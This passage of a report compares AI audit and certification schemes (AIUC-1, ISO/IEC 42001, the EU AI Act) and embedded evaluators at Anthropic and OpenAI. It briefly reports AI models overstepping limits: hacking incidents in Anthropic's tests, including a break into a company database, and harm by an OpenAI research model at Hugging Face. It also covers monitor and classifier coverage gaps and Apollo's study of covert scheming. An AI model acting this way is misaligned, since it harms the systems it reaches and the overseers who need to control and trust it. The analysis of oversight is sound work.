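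Those results are also the closest AIUC-1 comes to examining the weights. This limit hardly matters for a refund agent, but it matters a lot for an agent that can write and run code, because the developer may have tested the model in a different harness. OpenAI's evaluation after the Hugging Face incident showed how much difference the harness can make.

The criticism is weaker for the safety domain. Three of its 12 requirements call for outside experts to test the agent's outputs at least every three months, and a company can't meet those with a policy document.

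### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the company

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that a company uses to govern its AI. Schellman, which audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, says that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the whole organisation and AIUC-1 covers a specific use. The ISO certificate therefore resembles a shipping company's Document of Compliance, while the AIUC-1 certificate is closer to the one issued for a single ship.

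At the online shop, an ISO auditor would ask who may change the refund limit, how the shop assesses the agent's risks and how it corrects mistakes. The shop could hold the certificate while its agent was paying out four refunds of $85, as long as the shop had a sound process for finding and fixing such flaws. The ISO certificate would be better evidence about next year's agent than an AIUC-1 certificate, because the procedures should still apply after the shop replaces the model and rewrites the harness.

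ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from AIUC-1 in that national accreditation boards supervise its certifiers. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from India's board, NABCB, requires a certifier to have a legally enforceable agreement with each client covering every site in the audit scope, and to keep authority over its own decisions to grant, refuse or suspend certificates. AIUC accredits the AIUC-1 auditors itself, and Zeltser notes that no external accreditation body oversees the scheme.

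The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to AIUC-1, uses a separate framework, the AI Controls Matrix, in its own AI certification programme. The Alliance divides its guidance by role. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* has auditors confirm that a company's procurement policies include audit requirements for vendors. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* covers the AI features a company builds, how users interact with them and how those users are protected. The shop would need both, because it rents a model and builds an agent around it. Written roles make it less likely that two companies will each assume the other has checked something. Anthropic and Irregular could have used written roles before their hacking tests.

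### The EU AI Act divides duties by role

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test those models with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025.

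The strictest rules for whole systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make sure it keeps logs, and test its accuracy and security. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.

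Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement could have helped at a company where one engineer could approve a deletion alone at night, or where reviewers had less than four minutes per case.

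Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act deal with consoles and staff more directly than AIUC-1's compulsory requirements, but they set no error rate. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside certifier, with the main exception being some biometric systems. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, but it isn't obvious when an edit to a system prompt would count as a substantial modification.

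Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for uses such as employment, education and credit from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, it moved the start date from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

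The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not postponed for systems like the shop's agent. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms that the delay does not cover systems that interact directly with people, and Cobalt, a law firm, gives the duty's start date as August 2, 2026.

### The refund agent under all three

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because paying refunds is not a use the Act lists. If the shop sells to customers in the European Union, it has to make sure they know they are talking to an AI, but Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to its console or its reviewers. Both articles would apply from December 2027 if the shop also let the agent assess customers' credit to decide who may pay in instalments.

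| Part | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, refunds only | EU AI Act, if high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer's test results on dangerous misuse | How the shop chooses and assesses models | Developer's duties | Developer's duties |
| Refund limit | Settings, logs and simulated attacks | Who may change it, and how | Nothing specific | Provider's risk management and tests |
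| Operator console | Only if the shop selects optional items | Whether a procedure exists | Nothing specific | Design for oversight (Article 14) |
| Reviewers | Only if the shop selects optional items | Whether the shop defines their role and training | Nothing specific | Competence, authority and support of those assigned to oversight (Article 26) |

If the shop bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor's AIUC-1 certificate would cover the configuration that the auditor examined. AIUC warns banks that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the product properly. A shop that set its own limit to $10,000 would be using a certified agent in a way nobody had tested.

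An operator who approves every refund within two seconds could escape notice under all three, because the logs would be complete, the training records would be in order and the console would have a working "refuse" button. AIUC's testers already send the agent false refund requests every three months. To catch such an operator, they could let some of those requests through to the operator, with payment disabled, and count how many are refused.

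## Outside auditors inside AI companies

The auditors who examine the online shop's refund agent learn about the underlying model mostly from documents its developer supplies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending auditors into the companies that develop AI. The auditors would have deep access to non-public information, which they would use to check a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

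### Why the proposal covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor who tested only ChatGPT would have learned nothing about how OpenAI's managers decide whether to call the police. A model can also do harm before its release, as OpenAI's internal research model did at Hugging Face. The proposed audits therefore cover AI a company uses only internally, its information security, and how it makes safety decisions.

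Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at company-level risks | Recommended as the next step for the leading developers |
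| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does all this and can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The level matters because an auditor who accepted Anthropic's own list of test runs in July 2026 would have confirmed three hacking incidents and missed the fourth.

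Auditors should get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This could include access to the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise the documents for them.

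Auditors would list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them changed. They would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. DNV takes a similar approach to AI.

The proposal leaves out companies that only deploy other developers' models, so it would not have covered PocketOS or the online shop. But Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model or system it builds on.

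Several co-authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, that could do more of this work if the idea spreads. According to the paper, neither the co-authors nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR tried a short version of a company-level assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

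The wave of incidents that summer increased the pressure for a more permanent arrangement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

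Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

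METR's first major report from inside Anthropic followed on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

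METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to the opening note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

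For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR had started work two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The next report should show whether more evidence becomes public under the narrower right.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see what evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it well. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

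Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator could also read the redacted evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. This would make the result depend less on one team's judgement without giving rivals useful information.

Inside access has revealed something that outsiders couldn't have known. In its public August 2026 risk report on its own models, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from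 one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was not false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it gave readers the impression of a wider margin than the company believed it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

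METR had less information for its earlier reviews. In October it reviewed the same report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings using only the report. In May, METR (2026) had examined the research section of Anthropic's February risk report with some additional non-public material. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It found Anthropic's case inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

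The August risk report also disclosed a failure in the deployment infrastructure. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic then revised its past assessment of some chemical and biological risks. Tests of the weights could not have found the gap, but an auditor without inside knowledge of AI research could have looked for it by sending planted requests through each route into the service and checking which ones reached the classifier.

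### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add further details.

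| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
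| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; nothing published about internal-only models |

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays in publication. Apollo Research says OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research and Transluce can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

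Transluce gives the fullest account of its position. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

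These terms are still better than those in August, when OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only seven days of the Hugging Face incident. METR describes that work as a "brief independent investigation". In the new pilot, METR can pursue any evidence it finds within one training run, but OpenAI has again set the limits of the investigation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope when new issues emerge.

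Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training, and OpenAI's staff will use the findings to make improvements. That may be valuable, but if Goodfire later assessed the same training process, it would be checking its own work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx also says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

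### Whether employees can reach the assessors

OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo Research can talk to, and Apollo can ask to speak to others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

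OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because one employee may be mistaken or may reveal a secret unrelated to safety. But the rule discourages the people an auditor most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to tell an auditor if the company will know about the conversation in advance.

Interviews alone are a poor way to find such people. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge account. Suppose twelve people at a company of 2,000 know about a disputed decision, and assessors interview fifteen employees at random. The chance that they meet at least one of the twelve is

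1 − (1 − 12/2,000)^15 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. If the company chooses whom they interview, the chance could be zero. The twelve therefore need a way to contact the assessors in confidence, much as the ISM Code gives a ship's captain a named person on shore. Access to written records would help too, since people who disagree with a decision often do so in writing.

OpenAI's four pilots concentrate on models during training and internal use, not on the staff who review customers' conversations, so none of them would examine a case like Tumbler Ridge. The proposal from Brundage and colleagues covers both the models and the staff.

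### How independent are the assessors?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot remove these examiners. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

The criticism of METR's independence rests partly on METR's own disclosures. Some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

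METR runs on donations, so it has less of a financial conflict of interest than classification societies or SOC 2 auditors, whose clients pay them. It also publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. But it depends on AI companies for access and free computing, and a company could withdraw both after a hostile report. METR publicly criticised Anthropic in its May and November reviews, which is some evidence that this dependence hasn't stopped it from criticising companies. Those criticisms were mild compared with telling a company to stop training a model, and nobody knows how METR or the company would behave in that case.

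Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between an AI company and an audit role. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A separate body, modelled on the PCAOB, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. A common fund that every developer paid into would go further if that body also assigned the auditors.

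### Too few experts and no settled methods

METR's assessment at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks and addressed one question. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. If each kind of risk needed as much work as METR's assessment and auditors repeated the work every quarter, they would need about ten people at each company for most of the year, or 60 for six companies. Sixty is a small number compared with the accounting profession, but few people can judge a frontier training run, and some of them work for the companies being audited.

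Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't criticise or improve the methods, and standards can't develop from an evaluator's private judgement.

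This objection is strong for the question METR studied at Anthropic and for most of what OpenAI's assessors will examine, but much weaker for deployment infrastructure. Auditors already know how to find out who can edit a system prompt, which credentials an agent can use, how quickly staff respond to an alert and whether a classifier covers every route into a service. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover all deployments. In July, OpenAI's monitors did not cover all of its deployments.

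Accountants and security firms could therefore check access, changes, alerts and staffing, using the methods they already apply in SOC 2 audits. This would give the few specialists in model behaviour more time for training runs and alignment tests. The specialists would need to share their findings with the other auditors, who should, for example, search more thoroughly for stray credentials if the model tends to use them.

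### Should audits be compulsory?

All of these arrangements are voluntary. In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed legislation, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading companies.

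Sacks's objection has some force, because Anthropic already hosts evaluators and a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. If compulsory audits cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies could leave a dangerous model unaudited, since a small company could also build one. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by its capabilities rather than its developer's spending, so the audits they propose would include such a company. A public subsidy would help it pay for them.

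When audits are voluntary, careful developers pay for scrutiny and risk embarrassment, while others avoid both. Brundage and colleagues warn that this could put responsible companies at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to the least careful ones. A law requiring audits could also give auditors the authority that Gyges finds missing, provided a public body chose them and the company couldn't dismiss them. That would also reduce the risk of capture, because the largest developers would have less say over who examined them.

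State laws currently require much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and say to what extent they used outside evaluators. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and taking effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Neither law, as signed, requires an outside audit.

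California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A model breaking into a company's database during a test, as Anthropic's did, might not qualify. The state also depends on developers to notice and report the incidents that do qualify, and Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one.
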